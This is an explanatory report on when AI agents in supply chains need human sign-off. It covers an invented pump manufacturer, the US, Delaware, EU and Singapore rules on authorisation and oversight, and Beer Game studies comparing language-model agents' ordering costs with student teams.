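# Human Approval of Automated Supply-Chain Decisions and the Limits of Oversight at Machine Speed

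## Supply-chain decisions and the forms of human oversight

A supply chain is the network of suppliers, factories, warehouses and carriers that turns materials into products and brings them to customers. Even a medium-sized company makes hundreds of decisions a day about how much of each material to order, from whom, where to keep the stock and how to ship it. Software has long forecast demand and suggested order quantities, and some companies have recently begun to let it act on its own suggestions. Here, an *agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. An agent can send a purchase order seconds after a forecast changes, while the manager responsible for it may not look at a screen until the afternoon. Companies therefore need rules about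 which decisions must wait for a named person's approval and what kind of human control applies to the rest.

### An invented manufacturer

Wexmoor Pumps, an invented company with invented figures, makes water pumps for farms and heating engineers. It buys iron castings from a foundry, electric motors from two makers abroad, and seals, bolts and circuit boards from about 400 other suppliers. One plant assembles the pumps, and three warehouses hold them until wholesalers order. Wexmoor stocks 9,000 different parts and products. Each working day it places about 300 orders to replenish low stock, at an average of €2,000 each. Six planners manage ordering and freight, and the company recently gave them two agents. The ordering agent drafts replenishment orders and could also place them. The freight agent picks carriers and plans new routes for late shipments.

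### Levels of decision

*Strategic decisions*, such as closing a warehouse or opening a second plant, commit the company for years and are costly to undo. *Operational decisions*, such as placing a single replenishment order or rerouting one shipment, are frequent and short-lived. *Tactical decisions* fall between the two and settle how the company will use its existing network over the next season or year, for instance how many spare motors to carry through the winter.

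Besides frequency and duration, a third property matters for oversight. The *review window* is the time between a proposal and the last moment at which acting on it is still useful. If a carrier holds a price for 20 minutes, a planner who approves the booking after 25 has approved nothing. For Wexmoor the three properties might look like this (all figures invented):

| Decision | Level | How often | How long it binds | Review window |
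|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one warehouse with another | Strategic | Once in several years | Ten years or more | Months |
| Set spare stock of motors for the winter | Tactical | Every quarter | Three to six months | One to two weeks |
| Place a replenishment order | Operational | 300 a day | Until the plant uses the parts | Several hours |
| Move a late shipment to another carrier | Operational | 10 a day | One journey | 20 minutes |

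Gartner, a research and advisory firm, recommends that companies classify planning decisions as strategic, tactical or operational before deciding whether AI should support, augment or automate each one, as Gibson reported in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026). Its analysts see more room for automation in replenishment and in deciding which orders to serve first, and expect network design and inventory policy to still need human judgement. They class inventory policy as strategic, but it would be tactical at Wexmoor, which resets its spare stock every quarter. Companies therefore have to classify a decision by what it commits them to rather than by its name.

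A decision's level predicts its review window only loosely. The owner of a warehouse site may want an answer within four days on a ten-year commitment, while an order for bolts that the plant won't need until next month can wait a fortnight. The window depends on the supplier's cut-off time, the carrier's departure or the date stock runs out, not on how fast the agent works. If an agent takes two seconds to draft an order at 9 a.m. and the supplier accepts orders until 4 p.m., a planner has seven hours to review it, but the agent may have drafted 299 other orders for the same afternoon.

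### Forms of oversight

*Sign-off* is a named person's explicit approval of one proposed decision before it takes effect. If that person is in a meeting, the proposal waits or lapses. Sign-off therefore protects a company against bad actions but causes delay, which can also do harm when the plant is short of motors.

Under monitoring with power to intervene, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and its action stands unless the person watching stops it. A Wexmoor planner, for example, might see each new route on a screen and be able to cancel it until the lorry leaves the yard. This arrangement depends on the planner noticing a problem while the action can still be changed.

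*General authorisation* is approval given in advance to a class of decisions that meet stated conditions. These usually include *operating limits*, which are bounds on amount, rate, counterparties or total exposure within which the agent may act without sign-off. Wexmoor could let its ordering agent place any order up to €5,000 with an approved supplier, up to 400 orders a day, as long as undelivered orders never exceed €8 million in total (the normal level is about €6 million). Any order outside those limits would go to a planner. People exercise their judgement before any particular order exists, and it is disputed whether this still amounts to human oversight. Limits can also concern how a decision is structured. In SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, Arun Kumar of the technology firm Altimetrik describes a trigger that holds a delivery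 route for human review if it has too many stops or bypasses a regional hub.

In *after-the-fact review*, a person examines decisions that have already taken effect. The reviewer cannot prevent those decisions, but can cancel whatever can still be cancelled, correct the agent or tighten its limits. Some errors are hard to see any earlier. Kumar gives the example of a stock allocation that looks sound when it is made but four weeks later has left one region with too little stock and another with too much. To find out why, a planner needs a record of the data and business rules behind the allocation, and someone must have arranged to keep that record before the agent started work.

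Companies can combine these forms, and for operational work researchers already tend to favour alternatives to approving decisions one at a time. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research literature, lists approval mechanisms, intervention points and monitoring among the ways of keeping people involved. In its summary of replenishment, production scheduling and transport planning, people typically define constraints and supervise execution, which combines general authorisation with monitoring. This describes how researchers think the work should be divided, which may differ from what companies do.

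### Authority and autonomy

Rules about approval usually set an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish this from autonomy, which is how independently the agent makes those decisions in practice. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. Suppose Wexmoor's ordering agent may place orders up to €5,000 but consults a planner about most of them. It has broad authority but little autonomy. Now suppose the freight agent may only make proposals, and the planner on duty approves every one within two seconds. The agent has no formal authority to reroute anything, yet its choices go through unaltered. A company can find an agent's authority in its own rules, but to learn about its autonomy it needs records of how often people changed, questioned or stopped its proposals.

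An agent that interprets incoming information and ranks it by urgency influences the outcome before any final action is taken, and Trumpler and colleagues count this as a form of delegated authority. If the freight agent ranks a storm warning as unimportant, it proposes no new route, and the planner who must approve new routes has nothing to review. A sign-off requirement therefore doesn't cover proposals that an agent fails to make.

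### Wiener's argument about speed

The worry that people may be too slow to control machines is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a lecture in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the view that people must always be able to interfere with a machine because people built it. He granted that we may be able, in principle, to understand everything a machine does. But understanding takes time, and the machine may have finished its task long before we understand what it is doing. Human criticism of it, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who sees a wall and brakes, but too late to avoid hitting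 it.

Wiener then distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing that one should. People act through feedback, observing the results of their actions and correcting themselves. He compared an operator without timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he does not sense his body's position. Similarly, an owner may have a working off switch but not know when to use it.

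Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

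The argument rests on reasoning and examples, without measurements, and the examples describe two different failures. The driver has no time, while the bottle factory's owner has half a year to read a stock report but either has no report or isn't in the habit of reading it. The second failure can also happen at Wexmoor. Suppose a fault in the forecast adds €80 to each replenishment order of €2,000, which no planner reading a single order would notice. Over 300 orders a day and 26 five-day weeks, Wexmoor would buy 300 × €80 × 130 = €3.12 million of parts that nobody needs. Every order stays below €5,000, the number of orders does not change, and undelivered orders rise only from about €6 million to €6.24 million, so the agent never reaches the limits described above. A ceiling on the stock itself would have stopped the agent without anyone having to think at the machine's speed, just as a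 ceiling on unsold bottles would have stopped the factory. But somebody would have had to foresee that stock was the quantity to watch.

### What companies delegate in 2026

Wiener's problem becomes more pressing as companies hand over more supply-chain decisions to machines, and surveys suggest that most are at an early stage. MH&L's *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports a survey by the consultancy Capgemini of 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries. It found that 22% of their organisations had piloted or implemented agents, up from 16% in 2025. Of the executives, 84% wanted people to keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions, and the proportion expecting fully automated supply chains within three to five years had fallen from 37% to 25%.

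The Association for Supply Chain Management and the Digital Supply Chain Institute asked about AI use in 13 supply-chain functions, on a scale from 1 (no use of AI) to 5 (fully autonomous execution). MH&L's *Workforce Readiness is Bottleneck for Supply Chain AI Adoption* reports an average of 1.94, with demand planning highest at 2.28 and the handling of returned goods lowest at 1.59. Executives in Gartner's *The Messy Reality of Supply Chain Automation* described a similar limit. AI had been part of their processes for at least a decade, but most did not let a demand plan trigger autonomous action.

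Large deployments exist too, though mostly by the account of the companies themselves or their advisers. GE Appliances has put more than 800 agents into its factories, warehouses and logistics, and one of them automates communication with over 600 suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor*. The freight company C.H. Robinson has more than 30 agents, which have processed over three million shipment tasks, according to Deloitte's *the agentic supply chain*. Trumpler and colleagues mention that Walmart uses software from Pactum to automate negotiations with its many smaller suppliers. Counts of agents and tasks do not measure how many purchases or shipments went ahead without a person's approval, and a task may be anything from a commitment to pay a carrier to an answer to an email.

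Smaller companies that spoke to TechTarget were more specific about where they stop automating. Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical goods, runs a chatbot that answers questions from its coordinators, who then make the decisions. Its chief executive does not intend to let AI handle a delayed flight on its own, because someone must find another carrier, weigh the customer's options and tell the customs broker. The mattress maker Essentia feeds sales and freight costs into purchasing projections that change daily, and there too people make the decisions.

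Vendors describe the technology as more ready, though they do not fully agree. David Vallejo of the software company SAP told TechTarget that the technology is probably more mature than customers' trust in it, and that many lower-impact decisions can already run without people. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, another supply-chain software company, said it was "early days" for agents in conditions their designers had not planned for. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) claims that companies can now detect a disruption, decide and act in minutes, where this once took days. Metzger works for SAP, and the article names no company that has achieved this. Independent evidence on how well agents perform is mixed. The article also concludes that the faster agents can act, the more precisely a company must define thresholds and escalation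 paths before a disruption begins, which holds whether or not its claim about speed is right.

In its release of 18 March, Gartner (2026) predicts that 60% of supply-chain disruptions will be resolved without human intervention by 2031. Kumar's article attributes this figure to Gartner but then cites "the same survey" of 509 supply-chain leaders, as if they had supplied it. The survey, from October 2025, is separate from the prediction and concerns what will drive supply-chain performance over the next two years. Gartner does not explain how it arrived at 60% or what counts as a disruption or as resolving one, and it advises companies to restrict full automation to low-risk decisions for now.

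Gartner's other forecasts make the number harder to interpret. In April Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of enterprises using supply-chain software will have adopted agentic features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. Companies can adopt these features without letting them make decisions, and Gibson reported that by October the firm expected only 5% of organisations automating their planning to make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously in 2030. The March and October forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because the first counts disruptions and the second counts companies. Agents might resolve many small delays in firms where people still make nearly all the plans. But together the forecasts give little support to the idea that supply chains will soon run themselves.

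A company that writes rules for its agents now is therefore mostly deciding about authority it has not yet given them. It has to settle which decisions need a named person's sign-off before they take effect, and what human oversight can still mean for decisions whose review window is too short for anyone to read the proposal.

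## Which decisions law and company rules already reserve for people

Existing law recognises both sign-off on individual decisions and general authorisation given in advance. For everyday purchasing, it mostly lets management choose between them. It reserves a small number of large decisions for directors and shareholders, and US federal contracts for appointed officials.

### General and specific authorisation

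Since 1977, US securities law has required publicly traded companies to maintain internal accounting controls (15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(2)(B), also called section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Exchange Act). These controls must give "reasonable assurances" that transactions and access to company assets follow management's "general or specific authorization" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2017).

Specific authorisation concerns a single transaction. If Wexmoor's managing director approves a €600,000 casting machine, her approval covers only that machine, from that maker, at that price. Sign-off is therefore a form of specific authorisation. Auditing textbooks give price lists, customers' credit limits and automatic reorder points as examples of general authorisation. With a reorder point, management decides once that whenever stock of a certain bolt falls below 2,000, the company will buy 5,000 more. A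 clerk or a program can then place each order without asking anyone. Companies have automated replenishment this way for decades. The statute gives both kinds of authorisation the same standing.

A reorder rule fixes the quantity, so the manager who approves it knows what the company will buy at each level of stock. An agent built on a language model may choose the quantity, the supplier and the timing. Management can limit those choices without knowing in advance what the agent will do within the limits. The statute has no separate rule for such agents. It defines reasonable assurance as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. Whether a prudent official would let an agent spend €5,000 at a time depends largely on how well the agent performs.

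General authorisation also requires someone to check that its conditions hold. In November 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the provision, brought a case against the cable company Charter Communications over its share buybacks. The board had authorised buybacks only through trading plans that complied with an SEC rule on trades arranged in advance. The plans contained "accordion" provisions that let Charter change the amounts later. According to the SEC's order, discussed in an article on JD Supra, the company had no reasonably designed procedure for checking whether those provisions complied with the rule, and so traded repeatedly outside the board's authorisation. Charter paid $25 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. By the same reasoning, a company that lets an agent buy only from approved suppliers needs a reliable way to check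 every order against the current list.

Lawyers disagree about what the provision covers. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's 'Swiss Army statute'* finds little support in the text or its history for the SEC's broad use of it, and Mayer Brown argues that it covers only accounting controls. In 2024 a federal judge in New York refused to extend it to the cybersecurity controls of the software company SolarWinds. Purchases and payments are transactions on either reading, but a change of route that costs nothing extra may not be. The provision does not apply to private companies such as Wexmoor, though their auditors and lenders may expect similar controls.

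### Delegation-of-authority tables

Companies usually put these authorisations into practice through a delegation-of-authority table, which lists how much each role may commit. Wexmoor's might look like this (all figures invented):

| Role | Order from an approved supplier | New supply contract | Transport for one shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent | Up to €5,000 | None | None |
| Freight agent | None | None | Proposals only |
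| Planner | Up to €25,000 | None | Up to €4,000 |
| Purchasing manager | Up to €150,000 | Up to €150,000 | Up to €20,000 |
| Managing director | Up to €1 million | Up to €1 million | Any amount |
| Board | Above €1 million | Above €1 million | Not involved |

An order for €18,000 of seals needs a planner's sign-off, while the ordering agent's own row in the table is a general authorisation. A limit per order is not enough, because a planner who needs €60,000 of motors could place three orders of €20,000 and never ask the purchasing manager. Companies normally forbid employees to split orders this way, but an agent might do it without trying to avoid review, by reordering each time stock runs low. The table therefore also needs limits on combined orders over time, such as the daily number of orders and the €8 million total that Wexmoor already applies to its agent.

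The company must also define how it values a purchase. The rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, generally applies a threshold to the final expected value of a purchase, including all options (*FAR Overhaul*). Suppose Wexmoor signs a one-year contract for €100,000 with four optional extensions at the same price. The purchasing manager can approve it if only the first year counts, but if the options are included, the contract is worth €500,000 and only the managing director can approve it.

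Money is also a poor measure of some logistics decisions. The law firm Foley's advice to manufacturers, *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, describes an agent that avoids a bottleneck by sending temperature-sensitive goods through extreme heat or cold. The new route might cost no more and still ruin the cargo. Foley recommends documented limits on dollar values, volumes and route changes, beyond which the agent must pass the decision to a person. It also recommends writing these limits into the contract with the agent's vendor, because standard contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, and a year's subscription may cover very little of the cost of a warehouse full of unwanted parts.

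### Decisions for directors and shareholders

Company law determines who must make some of the highest-level decisions. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141 of the General Corporation Law places a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. Every director must be a natural person, according to the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, so a Delaware corporation cannot make a software agent a director. But because the business need only be under the board's direction, directors can leave daily management to officers, who delegate it to their staff. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, the board has a general power and duty to make business decisions, but some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

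Section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, covers one of those transactions. A corporation that wants to sell, lease or exchange all or substantially all of its assets needs a board decision and the approval of holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, at a meeting called with at least 20 days' notice. The statute does not define "substantially all". Faegre Drinker, another law firm, explains that courts ask whether the assets are quantitatively vital to the company's operation, and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose.

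If Wexmoor were a Delaware corporation, selling one of its three warehouses would probably not meet that test, while selling its only plant might. Building a second plant would need no shareholder vote under section 271, even though it could commit the company for 20 years. The legal list covers changes to the corporation and to what its shareholders own, so it only partly overlaps with strategic supply-chain decisions. Most decisions about plants and warehouses reach a board because the company's own rules require it.

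Delaware law lets directors consent in advance to board action taken without a meeting. All directors must consent to such action, and a director can arrange for their consent to take effect up to 60 days later, either at a set time or when a particular event occurs. The director can withdraw the consent until it takes effect. A company could similarly give an agent's general authorisation an expiry date, so that someone has to review it.

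The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute does not mention software, so it is unclear whether a director could rely in the same way on a software agent's proposal to close a warehouse if no officer had examined it.

### Buying for a government

The US government has stricter rules about who can commit its money. The FAR's *Subpart 1.6* (2026) allows only contracting officers to enter into and sign contracts on the government's behalf, and they can bind it only within the authority delegated to them. Contracting officers below the most senior levels receive a written certificate of appointment, commonly called a warrant, which states any limits on their authority beyond those already in law. Information about those limits must be readily available to the public.

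The public needs that information because a supplier cannot assume that a government official who seems to have authority actually has it. A private company may have to honour a contract signed by an employee who seemed to have authority, even if its internal rules gave him none. But the Supreme Court held in 1947, in *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill*, that anyone dealing with the federal government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his powers. An agreement made without authority does not bind the government unless an official with the necessary power later ratifies it. Ratification requires, among other things, that the government received a benefit, that the price is fair, and that funds were available when the commitment was made.

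*Subpart 1.6* does not mention AI, but it is clearly written for people. Anyone appointing a contracting officer must consider the candidate's experience, education, judgement, character and reputation. Agencies can give others authority for very small purchases, but only if they are agency employees or members of the armed forces. An AI agent could compare offers and draft an order, but nothing in the subpart would let it hold a warrant. The numbering of these rules may soon change. A rewrite of the whole FAR began with interim texts in 2025 and continued with proposed rules, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. *FAR Overhaul* keeps the rule on contracting officers under a different number. Under the proposed rules, subpart 1.6 would deal with forms, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

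Albania appeared to move away from reserving procurement decisions for people in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant that helped citizens obtain documents on the state's online portal. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make them free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight, and opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. So Diella had no published power to award a contract without an official when it was appointed.

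### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) contains the best-known legal duty to keep AI under human oversight. It applies only to high-risk systems, a category defined mainly by what the systems are used for. Providers, meaning the organisations that develop these systems or market them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), and disregard, reverse or stop what the system does. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

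Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require sign-off. A person who monitors the system and has the power to intervene may be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for public authorities, nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

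The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, defines oversight similarly broadly but does not claim to interpret the law. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which a reviewer who approves everything would not have.

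Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not include ordinary purchasing or network planning. Article 14 therefore does not cover Wexmoor's ordering agent, however much it spends, or a program that proposes warehouse sites. The article aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, while buying too many castings mainly harms the company that buys them.

The list includes some uses close to supply-chain work, such as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals mention systems that monitor water pressure. Article 14 would apply to such a system if a water company used it to prevent dangerous failures, but normally not to an agent that orders the company's spare pumps. The Act also covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products,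 such as lifts.

Another group on the list covers AI that recruits workers, decides on their promotion or dismissal, evaluates their performance, or allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. Wexmoor's freight agent would probably fall outside the list if it gave each delivery to whichever driver was free, but it would probably be included if it gave the best routes to drivers whose past behaviour it rated highly. A company can therefore bring a logistics agent under Article 14 by adding one feature that ranks people.

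These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported along with the Annex III change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It could protect a self-employed driver whom an agent stops hiring, but not a supplier that is a company.

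### Contracts that no person has read

Since around 2000, the law in most of the United States has generally not let a company withdraw from an automated agent's purchase just because nobody approved it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The act defines an electronic agent as any automated means that acts without a person's review, which includes a simple reordering program as well as a language model. A federal statute has a similar rule, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

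In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which binds no one until a state enacts it. Under the model law, as under UETA, a contract cannot be denied validity solely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A supplier could not rely on an order from a buyer's system if the buyer had no reason to expect the order and the supplier knew or should have known that the buyer did not expect it.

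In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what happens when automated trades go badly wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through software. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its systems off from outside price data, and few offers remained on the exchange. B2C2's software was set to sell ether in such conditions at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. Quoine's platform then automatically closed two other customers' positions by buying ether for them at about that price. B2C2 received around 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

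The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract, which made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore considered what the programmer knew or had in mind between writing the software and the trades, and found that he had not meant to exploit anyone's mistake. Lord Mance dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

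The majority's approach depends on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, so a court can infer something about each trade from what the programmer intended. An agent built on a language model may choose a price that neither its developer nor the company using it had considered, and the judgment does not settle whose knowledge would then count. Supply-chain errors will also often be harder to notice than a price 250 times too high. If Wexmoor's agent orders 5,000 seals instead of 500 at the usual price, the supplier may have no reason to suspect a mistake, and Wexmoor will probably have to pay.

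A delegation-of-authority table limits what an agent may do under the company's rules, but a supplier who has never seen the table may still be able to hold the company to an order that exceeds those limits. Wexmoor could agree with its suppliers that any order above €5,000 takes effect only when a planner confirms it. The limit would then be part of the contract, and a supplier that shipped an unconfirmed order of €40,000 would do so at its own risk.

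### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official advice on when an AI agent should stop and ask for human approval. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, presents the framework as guidance for organisations. The framework comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which revised it in May and June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which can include high-stakes actions, such as those that may create legal liability, and irreversible ones, such as making payments or sending communications. Unusual behaviour is another ground for approval, such as when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median distance. Users can also add their own checkpoints,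 such as purchases above a certain amount.

Read literally, this advice would send every Wexmoor order to a planner, since each order is a communication that creates a liability. IMDA evidently doesn't intend that, because it acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale and describes a person approving only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. It doesn't suggest an amount, and a test of reversibility doesn't supply one either, because an order for standard bolts may be cancellable until the lorry leaves while an order for custom castings may not be.

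One of IMDA's case studies comes closer to a method. Dayos, a company that automates business software, used an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went through without an engineer, and a reviewer examined a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnosed the problem and proposed a fix, but an engineer had to approve it. The agent did not handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes. The case study gives no error rates for the three groups, and IT requests are usually easier to undo than purchases.

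IMDA also advises that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. At Wexmoor, a planner with a limit of €25,000 could not let the agent place orders of €50,000. IMDA's default is to deny an action if the people who should approve it are unreachable. That is sensible for a change to a supplier's bank details, but denying an urgent order for motors could stop the plant.

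How long an approval lasts matters too. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese company Tencent described to IMDA, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command can last for the whole project. A user who approves one command may therefore unintentionally give a general authorisation. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, and a purchasing system that lets planners tick "always allow" would need a similar safeguard.

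The table below separates what the law requires from what official bodies recommend and what companies decide for themselves.

| Matter | Mandatory | Guidance | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders and freight | Companies publicly traded in the US: controls that keep transactions within management's authorisation | IMDA: human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Amounts, and the choice between sign-off and general authorisation |
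| Plants and warehouses | Delaware corporations: board and shareholder approval to sell substantially all assets | None in the sources above | Which other decisions go to the board |
| US federal contracts | A contracting officer acting within delegated authority | None in the sources above | Suppliers must check the officer's authority |
| AI in listed safety or employment uses in the EU | Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | EDPS: oversight should improve outcomes | The form of oversight, if it suits the risk |
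| Contracts made by agents | UETA: lack of human review does not prevent a contract | UNCITRAL: a model for states to enact | Confirmation procedures agreed with suppliers |

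## How well AI agents make supply-chain decisions

The law leaves most purchasing rules to management, so a company has to judge for itself how well its agents order and how bad their worst orders are. Researchers have studied agents' ordering mostly in simulations, especially the Beer Game, which management teachers have used since the 1960s.

### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

In the Beer Game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how many to produce. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players are not allowed to talk to each other. Shipments usually take two weeks to arrive. Players pay for every case they hold in stock and, in the usual version, twice as much for every case they owe but cannot deliver. Customers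 buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. The team tries to minimize the four firms' total cost.

Demand changes only once, but orders usually swing widely, and the swings grow at each step away from the customer. This is the *bullwhip effect*. Suppose every firm aims to stock twice the latest weekly order it received (the numbers are invented and ignore delays). When customers go from buying 4 cases a week to 8, the retailer orders 8 to replace what it sold and another 8 to raise its stock from 8 to 16. The wholesaler receives an order for 16, and by the same rule orders 16 + 24 = 40. The distributor then orders 40 + 72 = 112. A week later customers buy 8 again and the retailer orders 8, but the wholesaler now has far more stock than it wants and orders nothing. Delays make the swings worse, because many players forget the beer already on its way and order it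 again.

### Agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. Each week, each agent was told its firm's stock, backlog, latest order and latest delivery, and replied with the number of cases to buy. The researchers compared the results with games that more than 100 Georgia Tech students had played in teams, and report that the agents cut costs by up to 80% relative to the students.

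The 80% comes from 20-week games, in which a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family averaged $652 and the student teams averaged $3,207. (The model is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but as Qwen2.5 3B in its results table.) The agents in that set-up also knew the current customer demand and had a spending cap. With neither aid, the model still averaged $728, so most of the advantage came from the model itself.

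A few teams with very high costs raised the student average, even though the researchers had already excluded one that ran up $208,920. The remaining 11 teams' costs ranged from about $700 to $8,800, with a median of $1,735. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 without aids, 33% below the student average, but seven of the 11 teams did better. The best Qwen set-up had a lower average cost than any team, though it beat the best one by only 6%.

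Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same demand and instructions every time. In the table, variation means the standard deviation of total cost divided by the average total cost. The spending-cap figures are calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

| Agents | Average cost | Costliest of 30 runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
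| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Only six usable student results exist for the 25-week game, with a median cost of about $3,530. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick both cost more than that on average, and each model's worst run cost more than twice its average. A company runs its supply chain only once, so it cannot count on getting the average result.

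Performance also depended heavily on the choice of model and the information agents received. Replacing the older GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered costs by 70%, while two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone.

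Rewording the goal from minimising total cost to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs lowered GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The researchers describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but their table shows costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the Qwen model.

In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity in another version of the Beer Game. Their agent played only the retailer, while fixed formulas ran the other three firms. They compared nine ways of organising an agent, such as giving it a memory or letting several copies discuss each decision. Discussion produced the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model and the highest with GPT-4.1. A company that replaces its ordering agent's model or rewrites the agent's instructions therefore can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

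### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues noticed that the agents' inconsistency also grew along the chain, and called this *agent bullwhip*. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders change from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much its order for the same week differs between repeated games with identical demand. For firm *k* in week *t*, the measure is

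Ψₖ(t) = Var(qₖ,ₜ) / Var(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

where q is the order, firm *k* − 1 is the neighbour on the customer's side, and Var is the variance across runs. A ratio above 1 means that inconsistency has grown between the two firms. Suppose that in week 15 of four runs the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12 (invented numbers). Both average 8, but the variances are 0.5 and 8, so the ratio is 16. Long and colleagues also speak of agent bullwhip when the variance of a single firm's orders grows from one week to the next.

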